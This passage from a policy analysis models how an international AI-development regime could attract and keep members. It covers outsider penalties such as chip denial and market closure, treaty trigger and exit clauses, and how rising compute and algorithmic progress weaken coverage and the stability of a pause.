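The United States does $8.2 billion better by staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better by joining if there is one. About 70 percent of that difference is the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain by taxing the remaining outsiders, and that gain disappears once everyone has joined. Refusing to sell chips brings in no such revenue. If the tariff's only effect were the $15.6 billion penalty, joining would be better by $7.4 billion.

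A penalty also works less well when the rules are strict. In Nordhaus's model, most regions would rather pay the tariff than a carbon price of $100. The club then has so few members that its tariff does little harm, and the world's average carbon price can end up lower than under a $50 target. Strict AI rules have a similar effect because they raise L. If L is 0.71, as for a moderate cheater under Gan's 69-month rule, a penalty of 0.5 leaves the threshold at 1.11, which is more than full coverage. P has to reach about 0.6 for full coverage to be enough.

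### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus's results depend on outsiders not retaliating with tariffs, which the proposed treaty would change trade law to forbid. *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) examines what happens if they do.

Suppose some of ten identical countries form a club, and members and outsiders tax imports from each other. In a club of five, a member faces tariffs from five outsiders. If it left, it would face tariffs from only the four remaining members, so the tariffs give it a reason to leave. In a club of six, a member faces tariffs from four countries and would face them from five if it left. Such sanctions therefore strengthen a club that includes more than about half of the countries and weaken a smaller one. Barrett and Dannenberg reached a similar result.

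Hagen and Schneider then simulated all 32,767 possible coalitions of 15 regions. With retaliation, a coalition needed well over half of world GDP before sanctions helped it, and having no coalition was always stable. Some coalitions with 32 to 58 percent of world GDP were stable without tariffs, although they cut emissions by only around 1 percent. Adding tariffs and retaliation would have made most of these coalitions unstable. A club that introduces sanctions too early could therefore lose existing members.

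A country's share of world GDP can be very different from its share of AI compute. About 72 percent of recently acquired compute is in the United States, which had 22 percent of world GDP in the 2011 data that Hagen and Schneider used. Adding Europe, Japan and Canada brings the GDP share to 59 percent. The United States could deny other countries chips with the help of a few suppliers, but it would need many more allies to win a tariff war. In the published version of their study, Hagen and Schneider found that a climate club needs both Europe and the United States for sanctions to succeed.

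### Denying chips and closing markets

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an AI agreement can work without every country joining if its members control the chip supply. MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. It proposes that members refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Members would also gather their own chips into monitored data centers so that outsiders could not rent them.

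Chip denial can hurt outsiders even when few of the world's AI developers belong to the regime, because a handful of countries control the supply chain. If denial reduced an outsider's payoff by 0.5 at any level of coverage, the penalty would be subtracted from the numerator of the formula instead of added to the denominator. The threshold would then be 0.0876 / 0.4, or 0.22, compared with 0.65 for a penalty that grows with coverage.

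That figure is too optimistic for a developer that already has chips. MIRI expects outsiders' chips to wear out or become obsolete, but this takes years, and smuggling would replace some of them. MIRI also regards the United States and China as essential members. These two countries host about 82 percent of compute, so the agreement would cover most compute even if many other countries stayed out.

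The proposal would also change other terms by banning members from importing outsiders' AI services and giving members access to shared compute for socially beneficial uses. The shared compute raises ΔV, but members would have to agree on how to divide it. Nordhaus gives an example of how such bargains fail. Three countries split 300 units equally, then two agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of the other two more than 110, and no division is stable. With a fixed rule for allocating compute, members would not have to renegotiate each year.

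To make leaving less attractive, MIRI would give a departing state 12 months to help neutralize its large chip clusters and other assets it could use to build superintelligence. A state that leaves to race has little reason to cooperate, so the remaining members would need to be able to disable the chips without its help.

MIRI proposes sanctions against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, then cyberattacks, then seizing or disabling their hardware, and in extreme cases destroying it. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries respond to forbidden weapons programs. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. This suggests that penalties can make a program expensive without stopping it, a serious limitation if, as MIRI believes, a single superintelligence project could kill everyone.

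MIRI concedes several problems with partial membership:

- Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a small number of researchers moving abroad could help an outsider a lot. MIRI would make it illegal for members' citizens to assist banned research anywhere, and would fund safer jobs for them. Such rules lower L only if members can enforce them abroad.
- Watching outsiders is expensive, especially early on, when there are many to watch and few members to share the work. If this costs a member 0.1 at zero coverage and falls steadily to nothing at full coverage, the threshold rises from 0.65 to 0.69.
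- Outside firms can charge less because they skip safety work. Members' firms may then lobby their governments not to join. An import ban protects them at home but not in markets outside the regime.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) rely less on chip controls. They argue that export controls work only temporarily, because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. They want democracies to use a digital border to block AI services that aren't certified as meeting verifiable safety standards. A developer could prove compliance with cryptographic records showing which model it ran and what the model did.

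Under such a certification scheme, a foreign developer might qualify even if its government refused to join, much as a country outside the Montreal Protocol could keep trading if it followed the protocol's limits. This gives the developer's government less reason to retaliate. But like any rule about sales, certification does not cover models kept for internal use.

### How large could the penalty be?

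Nobody has measured P for an AI regime, but Gan's model can translate it into a delay. A lab whose lead is worth 0.3 is about 11 months ahead of two evenly matched rivals and has a 53 percent chance of winning the commercial prize. The table shows how much the lab loses if, at full coverage, chip denial sets it back a given number of months. This calculation is not Gan's, and it depends on the model's assumed inputs.

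| Delay (months) | Chance of winning the prize (%) | Penalty (P) | Threshold (c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 0 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 42 | 0.17 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 36 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| No chance of winning | 0 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

A penalty of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to a delay of about 20 months. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, a lab 20 months behind has about a tenth as much compute as its rivals. Rhodium projects that the United States will have a 6-fold compute advantage over China in 2027, or 12-fold with strict controls. At the same doubling rate, a 6-fold advantage corresponds to a delay of about 16 months and a penalty of 0.41, and a 12-fold advantage corresponds to about 22 months and a penalty of 0.52.

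These figures are probably too high for chip denial alone. China had less compute than the United States before the controls began, so the controls didn't cause the whole gap. Developers can also copy published methods, which lets them catch up with less compute.

Closing members' markets to outsiders would add to the penalty. If those markets account for 60 percent of the prize's value, losing them would impose a penalty of 0.48 on the same lab, or 0.61 together with a 12-month delay. The combined penalty is smaller than the sum of the two separate penalties because market access is worth less to a lab that is less likely to win. A penalty of 0.5 is plausible for a commercial developer that needs both foreign chips and foreign customers. Closing markets would be a much smaller penalty for a government that wants AI mainly for its military.

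### Will members impose the penalty?

Outsiders will ignore a penalty if they expect members not to impose it. Barrett objects to sanctions in general because they often hurt the countries imposing them. The Montreal Protocol partly avoided this problem because members already wanted to stop production from shifting to outsiders, and banning imports helped them do so. A ban on outsiders' AI services has similar support from members' own developers, who would otherwise lose business to cheaper competitors. But the developers' customers would lose access to those cheaper services.

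Denying chips to outsiders is harder to sustain because chipmakers lose sales. They lose few sales while AI chips are scarce, since members will buy whatever outsiders can't. Once supply catches up, chipmakers lose more and have more reason to lobby for exemptions.

Members also need to be strong compared with the outsider. If the United States stayed out, coverage by location could not exceed 28 percent, and a penalty of 0.5 at full coverage would shrink to 0.14. Hagen and Schneider cite work by Böhringer and Rutherford, who found that even a trade war would not be a credible threat to make the United States rejoin the Paris climate agreement, because the country has too much market power. The United States also used threats to get an exemption from the global minimum tax. A regime would have to bring in an outsider of that size with benefits or side agreements rather than penalties.

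Outsiders may also respond by forming a rival bloc. Nordhaus's model allows only one club, partly to keep the number of combinations manageable, so it can't show this. An AI bloc with its own chips, cloud services and customers could replace some of what the regime withholds. If it replaced 40 percent, P would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 and the threshold would rise from 0.65 to 0.84. The regime would then need Meta as well as the three largest labs.

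## Write the clause that starts the obligations

With an outsider penalty of 0.5, each of the five leading labs would do better inside a large regime than outside it, but the first to join would be worse off until others followed. A trigger clause prevents this by letting parties sign at any time but starting the obligations only when a stated number or share of parties has joined. If too few sign, the early signers have lost little more than the time they spent negotiating.

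### What a trigger changes

A trigger also stops free riding by any party whose signature the regime needs. In Barrett's ten-country example, a country that stays out while the other nine contribute gets 9, compared with 6.5 if it joins them. But if the treaty starts only when all ten have joined, staying out means there is no treaty and the country gets nothing, so it joins.

The same reasoning applies to the lab whose joining threshold was 1.47 without a penalty (L = 0.3 and W = 0.4). That figure compares membership with staying outside a regime that others keep. A lab whose signature completes the trigger chooses between the regime and no regime at all. If it refuses, it has no rule-bound rivals to overtake and no extra safety to enjoy for free, so L and W both drop out. It gains by signing if

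0.80t − 0.2876 > 0

where t is the share of compute at which the obligations begin. Any trigger above 0.36 meets this condition.

But the clause protects the regime only while it is forming. Once the obligations have begun, they usually still bind the remaining members when one leaves. If all five labs are members, OpenAI earns 0.51. If it then leaves, the other four still hold about 72 percent of the labs' compute and OpenAI earns 0.59, so it has a reason to leave even though it had a reason to join. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012 and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and both treaties remained in force.

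A trigger is therefore most useful when the joining threshold is below 1 and the only difficulty is reaching it. Members will then want to stay if the trigger is at least as high as the threshold. With a penalty of 0.5, the threshold is 0.65, or 0.69 on paper if 6 percent of compute leaks. A trigger of 70 percent would be high enough, and the three largest labs could meet it. A trigger of 50 percent would start the obligations while each member could still do better by leaving.

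### Triggers in real treaties

Almost all environmental treaties have a trigger, according to an analysis cited in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012). The table lists the trigger conditions in seven treaties on pollution, weapons and shipping.

| Treaty | Parties required | Further condition | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
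| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 43, including the US, Britain and the Soviet Union | None | 1968 | 1970 |
| MARPOL (pollution from ships) | 15 | 50% of the world's merchant tonnage | 1973, revised 1978 | 1983 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 | Two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals | 1987 | 1989 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | None | 1996 | Not yet |
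| Kyoto Protocol | 55 | 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 1997 | 2005 |
| Ballast Water Management Convention | 30 | 35% of the world's merchant tonnage | 2004 | 2017 |
| Hong Kong Convention (ship recycling) | 15 | 40% of the world's merchant tonnage and a minimum recycling capacity | 2009 | 2025 |

A small change in the wording of this clause can delay a treaty by years. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty as needing all five nuclear powers of the time to join before it took effect. The treaty names only the three governments that hold its official copies. China and France did not join until 1992, so requiring all five would have delayed the treaty by 22 years.

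Kyoto's emissions condition counted only industrialized countries, which gave a few of them great power over whether the protocol took effect. The United States had produced about 36 percent of the counted emissions and Russia about 17 percent. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the others could not reach the required 55 percent without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russian membership in the World Trade Organization.

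The test-ban treaty shows how badly a long list of required parties can work. Each of the 44 states it names can keep it from taking effect, and after thirty years several still do, including the United States and China.

Shipping conventions count tonnage by flag, so they give the most power to registries. A convention that needs 50 percent of tonnage to take effect is hard to bring into force if Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands all refuse. The Hong Kong Convention met its conditions for entry into force in June 2023, when Bangladesh and Liberia joined. An AI regime that counted compute by owner would similarly give Amazon and Microsoft power over rules meant for the developers who rent from them.

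### Why a large party may want a lower trigger

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that could free ride would agree to a minimum participation clause, which makes free riding harder. In their model, countries set the minimum before deciding whether to join. They accept a binding minimum because it supports a larger coalition than would otherwise form, though it may still not include every country.

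McEvoy and colleagues give a simple version for identical players who don't yet know who will have to contribute. In the ten-country example, a contribution costs the contributor 3.5 and gives every country 1. If the trigger is s countries, each country has an s-in-ten chance of having to contribute, so its expected payoff is s − 0.35s, or 0.65s. This payoff is 2.6 with a trigger of four and 6.5 with a trigger of ten, so every country votes for ten.

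The vote changes if a country is confident it can stay out, because it would get 9 with a trigger of nine and only 6.5 with a trigger of ten. *Minimum participation rules with heterogeneous countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2009) extended the theory to countries that differ. Differences in size make confidence about staying out more likely, because everyone can see whose absence a given trigger would allow.

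Suppose L is 0.3, W is 0.4, there is no penalty, and the five labs are negotiating the trigger. With a 70 percent trigger, the other four can start the regime without OpenAI, which then earns 0.59 outside while they earn 0.29 each. With a 75 percent trigger, they can't start without OpenAI, and if all five join, each earns 0.51. OpenAI therefore has a reason to bargain for 70 percent, while the other four have a reason to insist on 75.

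A large party can also want a low trigger for a better reason. If it would gain from a regime of three or four labs, it won't want to give the smallest lab a veto. With a trigger of 95 percent, SpaceXAI could demand major concessions for bringing in the last 10 percent of compute. Other negotiators may find it hard to tell which motive a large party has.

### Who refuses first

OpenAI gets the better of those two outcomes only if the other labs believe it will stay out. McEvoy's *Not It* tested whether people try to refuse early so that others will contribute instead. Students in groups of ten had a fixed time to join a coalition or opt out, and could see what the others had done. Coalitions formed in 96 percent of trials when contributing was cheap and three members were enough, but in only 62 percent when it was expensive and six were needed. Most of the first decisions were to join in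 the cheap version and to opt out in the expensive one.

The cost and the required number rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But in both versions, every coalition that failed would have made its members better off. Some students refused early to force the rest to contribute, and too many did this for those coalitions to succeed.

### When groups choose their own trigger

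McEvoy and colleagues had 72 students, in groups of six, set the trigger over 20 rounds. Each student started a round with 10 units and could give them up to provide an average of 4.5 units to everyone in the group. The group first voted on how many members a coalition needed. Students then joined or refused one at a time, and each could see whether the coalition still depended on them.

In half the groups, every contribution helped, so the best outcome was for all six to join. These groups chose a trigger of six in 72 percent of rounds, and when they did, the coalition formed 95 percent of the time.

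In the other groups, only the first three contributions helped, so the best outcome for the group was for three students to contribute and three to free ride. With average payoffs, members would earn 13.5 and outsiders 23.5, while everyone would earn 10 if no coalition formed. These groups chose a trigger of three in about half of the rounds, and the coalition then formed less than half of the time. The efficient three-member coalition appeared in 23 percent of all rounds, and all six students joined in 18 percent, which wasted three contributions.

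McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to inequality aversion, a dislike of earning less than others. A student whose refusal would end the coalition gives up 3.5 units by refusing, but also stops three free riders from earning 10 units more than a member. Of the 31 failures under a trigger of three, 18 came from students who had voted for that trigger. They may have wanted a coalition to form without them.

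Gerber and colleagues tested whether a lower trigger produces more agreements. They put 196 students into groups of four for ten rounds. Each student had 20 units, and every unit contributed gave 0.4 units to each of the four students in the group. Members of an agreement had to contribute all their units.

| Trigger | Rounds with an agreement (%) | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
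| All four | 57 | 13.6 |
| Three of four | 44 | 9.3 |
| All four, then three if that fails | 53 | 12.4 |

The differences in the number of agreements are not statistically significant, but the lower trigger didn't help. It required fewer members but made each student less likely to join, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Students were also less willing to join in the round after a three-member agreement. The fallback to three let some groups reach an agreement after unanimity failed, but they were less likely to do so than groups that had the three-member trigger from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that students took the failure as a sign that somebody meant to free ride.

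They also read their data as evidence against widespread inequality aversion, because many groups accepted an agreement that left one student out. The two experiments are more alike than their interpretations suggest. Under the standard model, a student in either game refuses a three-member coalition if their dislike of falling behind is above about 0.6 on the model's scale. Coalitions formed in 48 percent of rounds in the first experiment's three-contribution game and in 44 percent of rounds in the second under the lower trigger. McEvoy and colleagues have stronger evidence about motives, since their students could see that they were ending the coalition. Gerber's students chose at the same time, so some coalitions may have failed just because two students each hoped to be the one left out.

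Weakening the obligations may not attract more members either. In the experiment Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm report in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, few students joined when the experimenters fixed what members had to contribute, and lowering that requirement didn't attract more. More joined when each member proposed a minimum and the lowest proposal became the rule. An AI regime that copied this procedure would probably attract more labs, but the lab least worried about safety would set the minimum for all of them.

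### What students can't show about states

Students in these experiments risked a few euros or dollars. They had roughly equal stakes, could not pay one another to join, and could try again a few minutes later. A government answers to a legislature and to its own industries, and may have only one chance in a decade to ratify.

The experiments also guaranteed that members contributed, so they show how people respond to a trigger before an agreement starts, but not whether members would later leave or cheat.

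The biggest doubt is whether unanimity would work as well among governments as it did in the laboratory. A student who blocks an agreement of four loses 12 units that round, which is a strong reason to reconsider in the next. Governments that block the test-ban treaty have kept their freedom to test for thirty years with few visible consequences. The laboratory results are good evidence that a lower trigger doesn't guarantee more agreements, but they only weakly support requiring every state to join before the obligations start.

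### Triggers that companies wrote for themselves

The leading AI companies have no treaty, but their safety policies already make some commitments depend on what rivals do.

| Company and policy | How rivals' conduct affects it | If a rival has weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Promises to delay a dangerous model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or to match rivals if all of them have strong safeguards | No promise to delay, though Anthropic may still do so |
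| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Considers how much risk a model adds to what already exists | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | States that society is safe only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection | No fixed response |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its latest policy on December 2, 2026. OpenAI's policy is less settled. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting it in August. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants to require before training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

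OpenAI's 2025 clause applies when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own, but only if it announces the change, judges that the change adds little to the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. Because of the last condition, safeguards must stay above those of the least protective outsider. Suppose two companies with this clause have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and an outsider releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 3. Both companies may drop to 4, but neither may drop to 3.

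Anthropic's promise to match its rivals works in the opposite direction, like a trigger of 100 percent. If all the companies wrote the same clause and nothing else, each could wait for the others and none would ever have to act. Anthropic's separate promise to delay while it has a clear lead partly avoids this. Its policy also says that if a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

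Both kinds of clause can support high standards if companies can see and trust each other's safeguards. Otherwise, those standards can start to fall, because one company may lower its own over a mistaken belief about a rival's safeguards and give a third company grounds to do the same. Companies have an incentive to find such grounds because safeguards use compute. OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin.

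Companies' safety thresholds are already difficult to compare. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind's only cyberattack threshold describe roughly the same harm. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent to OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold, and Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. A company could therefore conclude that a rival lacks comparable safeguards when the two have only defined the danger differently. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, which would give every company's clause the same test.

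Some recent steps don't depend on rivals. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures catch up. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices spread because recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. This may work for a practice that costs little, but it's harder to believe for a long delay. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also calls for legislation that would set speed limits for the whole industry.

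OpenAI's proposals rely more on collective action by the labs. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for such action, backed by government measures that change the labs' incentives. OpenAI has since proposed shared capability limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. It has not yet specified the first limit or the test for passing it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), so rivals cannot know what they would be agreeing to match.

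### A treaty that waits for evidence

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a different kind of condition. Members would regulate all AI development above a compute threshold, including military projects if possible. Government AI safety institutes would audit models during training. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. Scholefield and colleagues regard the United States and China as essential members.

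Audits would begin when the treaty takes effect, but a pause would depend on evidence of danger rather than the number of members. This makes the treaty easier to join. Suppose a pause would make defection worth 0.71, as under Gan's strictest rule, but a state thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the institutes will order one. When it signs, its expected L is 0.07. With W at 0.4 and no penalty, the joining threshold is 0.90.

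If the institutes order a pause, L rises to 0.71 and the threshold to 2.49. A state that joined when defection looked unprofitable now has a strong reason to leave. It may stay if the evidence behind the order convinces it that its own project might cause a catastrophe, because a lead would then be worth less to it.

That will be difficult with current tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so each government could end up judging its own leading developer. One remedy they discuss is to agree in advance on tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a trial of whether AI helps beginners make a biological weapon. If the test were chosen only after a dangerous model appeared, the developer's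 government could easily dispute the choice.

### Drafting choices

A trigger that counts parties is easy to check but doesn't reliably indicate how much compute the regime covers. If any three of the five leading labs could start a regime, it might begin with 74 percent of the five labs' combined compute or with only 46 percent. A trigger that requires a minimum share of compute avoids this problem, but a lab can then block the regime by staying out if the other labs' combined share is below the threshold.

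| Trigger (% of the five labs' compute) | Fewest labs that can meet it | Labs with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | None |
| 67 | 3 | None |
| 75 | 4 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| 85 | 4 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta |
| 95 | 5 | All five |

A veto is useful when a lab would gain from staying outside, because the lab can't free ride on a regime that won't start without it. If the lab would want to join anyway, the veto mainly lets it demand concessions. A regime with a strong penalty can therefore use a trigger of around 70 percent, while one without a penalty needs a higher trigger and has to accept the hard bargaining that results.

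A treaty between states should name a party only if the regime would be pointless without it. The United States has about 72 percent of recently acquired compute, counted by location, so a trigger above 28 percent can't be met without it. China has about 10 percent, so a trigger of 80 or even 89 percent could be met without it. If the negotiators think China is essential, they have to name it. Naming two states, or three as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, lets far fewer states keep the treaty from taking effect than naming 44, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does.

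The clause should also cover what happens when a member leaves. An exit trigger suspends the obligations if coverage falls below a stated level. In the five-lab example, with L at 0.3, W at 0.4 and no penalty, every lab would eventually leave an ordinary regime. If the obligations end when coverage drops below 75 percent, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind can leave without ending them, but one of the three smaller labs can. If SpaceXAI leaves, coverage settles at 90 percent, because each of the other four then earns 0.43 by staying and nothing by leaving.

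This works only if the labs believe that the obligations will end. If Meta left next, the remaining three would earn 0.30 each by keeping the rules and nothing by dropping them, so they would want to waive the exit trigger. If Meta expects a waiver, it can earn 0.59 by leaving. The suspension should therefore be automatic, and a waiver should need every remaining member's consent and a new ratification. That makes the threat more believable, but one departure could then end safety rules that the other members still want.

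A long notice period reduces this danger by giving members time to bring a departing member back. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, which is short when the largest AI training runs double in size every six months. The departing member should remain under inspection until its notice expires, or it could use the time to build its lead.

Coverage can also fall without anyone leaving, if outsiders buy chips faster than members do. An exit trigger based on coverage would then end the obligations even if every member had complied. A trigger based only on withdrawals would avoid that, but it would keep members bound while their share of the world's compute shrank.

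## Keep the threshold met as compute and algorithms improve

A regime's share of frontier compute can stop being enough even if it never changes. The same small share outside the regime amounts to more chips each year, and better algorithms let each chip do more. During a long pause, a secret project also needs less time to catch up, so cheating becomes more tempting.

### What 5 percent can do

A regime that covered 95 percent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January 2026 total would leave 750,000 outside. Each can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If one project pooled them all and used 40 percent of that speed, it would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU AI Act's compute threshold, in about four days.

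The total had grown to 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis. The table projects the stock from the end of 2025, assuming sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| End of year | World total (millions) | 5% remainder (millions) | Time to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Coverage that would keep the remainder at 1 million (%) |
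|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.9 days | 95.0 |
| 2026 | 53 | 2.7 | 26 hours | 98.1 |
| 2027 | 136 | 6.8 | 10 hours | 99.3 |
| 2028 | 342 | 17 | 4 hours | 99.7 |

By the end of 2028, 5 percent of the world's compute would nearly equal all the compute bought by the end of 2025.

These times assume a single owner, which is the worst case. If ten owners split the original 750,000 equally, each would need about 39 days. The size of the largest outside pool therefore matters more than the total, at least while training has to happen in one place.

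Members' share of compute can also fall. If their compute doubles each year while outsiders' triples, coverage drops from 75 percent to 67 percent after one year and 57 percent after two. It falls below 72 percent, the joining threshold for a free-riding gain of 0.4, in less than five months.

### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year, which compounds to a factor of 9 to 3,600 over two years.

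The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The factor of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the gains from later stages of training. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and gets a factor of 16 to 60. In replies to critics, its author agrees that leaving out proprietary models without good compute estimates is a weakness, but expects that this makes the result too low.

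*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that some algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. The main example is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models, which brings a larger advantage as runs grow. The paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency by 2023 and attributes close to 90 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to improvements of this kind. The remaining improvements would together give only about a 2.4-fold gain. An outsider with few chips may therefore gain less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest.

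Most of the other evidence is nearer the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months, a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from different tests on one scale, reports higher rates than earlier work but finds them broadly consistent with it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says a factor of ten or more is possible, but also that all such estimates rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions.

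Today, about 96,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month, so the remainder of 750,000 could complete about eight training runs of that size at once. The next table shows what the same chips could do later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips to match today's model in a month, after one year | Models that 750,000 chips could train at once | Chips needed after two years | Models at once |
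|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 32,000 | 23 | 11,000 | 70 |
| 10-fold | 9,600 | 78 | 960 | 780 |
| 60-fold | 1,600 | 470 | 27 | 28,000 |

The bottom row is hard to believe and is best read as an upper limit. But even at the lowest rate, a compute limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would have to drop to about 10<sup>25</sup> after two years to keep out the same models. If the limit stays fixed, coverage would have to rise instead, from 95 percent at the end of 2026 to 99.3 percent a year later and 99.9 percent a year after that, because the number of chips is growing too.

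Members also get better algorithms, so a fixed share of compute may still keep them in the regime. But it won't stop outsiders' models from improving after the members sign.

A regime could try to slow the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, from whistleblower rewards to automated review of developers' code. Compliance is hard to check because some research needs little equipment. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But proving that an idea works at the frontier takes far more compute, and perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

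Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's progress would take at least ten years. The guess is for human researchers, but Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the work by the time any agreement takes effect.

### Options that governments can't get back

Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Some can be undone, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections. Widespread ownership of untracked chips is difficult to undo, and better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to undo.

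Three of these developments change what coverage is worth:

- **Training spread over many sites.** If developers learn to do this efficiently for the most capable models, small clusters that a regime ignores could add up to a large training run. The whole remainder would then matter, and not only its largest pool.
- **Released models.** Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, a regime that covers 99 percent of compute can't stop people from using it.
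- **Stockpiling.** States that expect a ban may buy chips before it starts, so long negotiations can enlarge the remainder.

Keeping a dangerous model secret is of limited help, because copies are easy to make and, as Barnett points out, a developer cannot reliably prove to a rival state that it deleted them all. Preventing the training run is therefore much easier than containing the resulting model.

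Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips are too many or what a new model will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because a clear warning may come too late. This conclusion suits MIRI's program, but the argument also holds for milder rules. A regime can raise a limit it lowered too early, but it can't make an efficient algorithm secret again if it waited too long.

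### Why a pause gets harder to police

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how long two rival countries could sustain a pause if one is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas (diffusion).

A simplified version with constant research speeds shows how the follower's own research and copying combine. Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead and stops. Each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research, plus 13.2 percent of the remaining gap from copying. At its starting pace of 16.6 points a month, it would catch up in six months, but it slows down because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. After six months it is still 31 points behind, and it needs another six to draw level.

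In Gan's full model, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, and catching up also takes 12 months. This is the response window, the time the leader has to detect a secret project and restart its own. (Gan's main example assumes that restarting takes no time.)

If both countries pause but keep installing chips to serve customers, the gap in ability stays the same. A secret project that starts a year into the pause has more chips than one that starts on the first day, so it closes that gap sooner. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. Under these assumptions, the window shrinks to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

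To find out when the pause fails, Gan gives each country four payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time 3.2. A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6, so it would rather restart once it learns of the cheating. A cheater that the rival catches in time therefore ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops paying once the chance of that reaches 32 percent, since

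0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32 percent. But neither country will accept a monitoring burden greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
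| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
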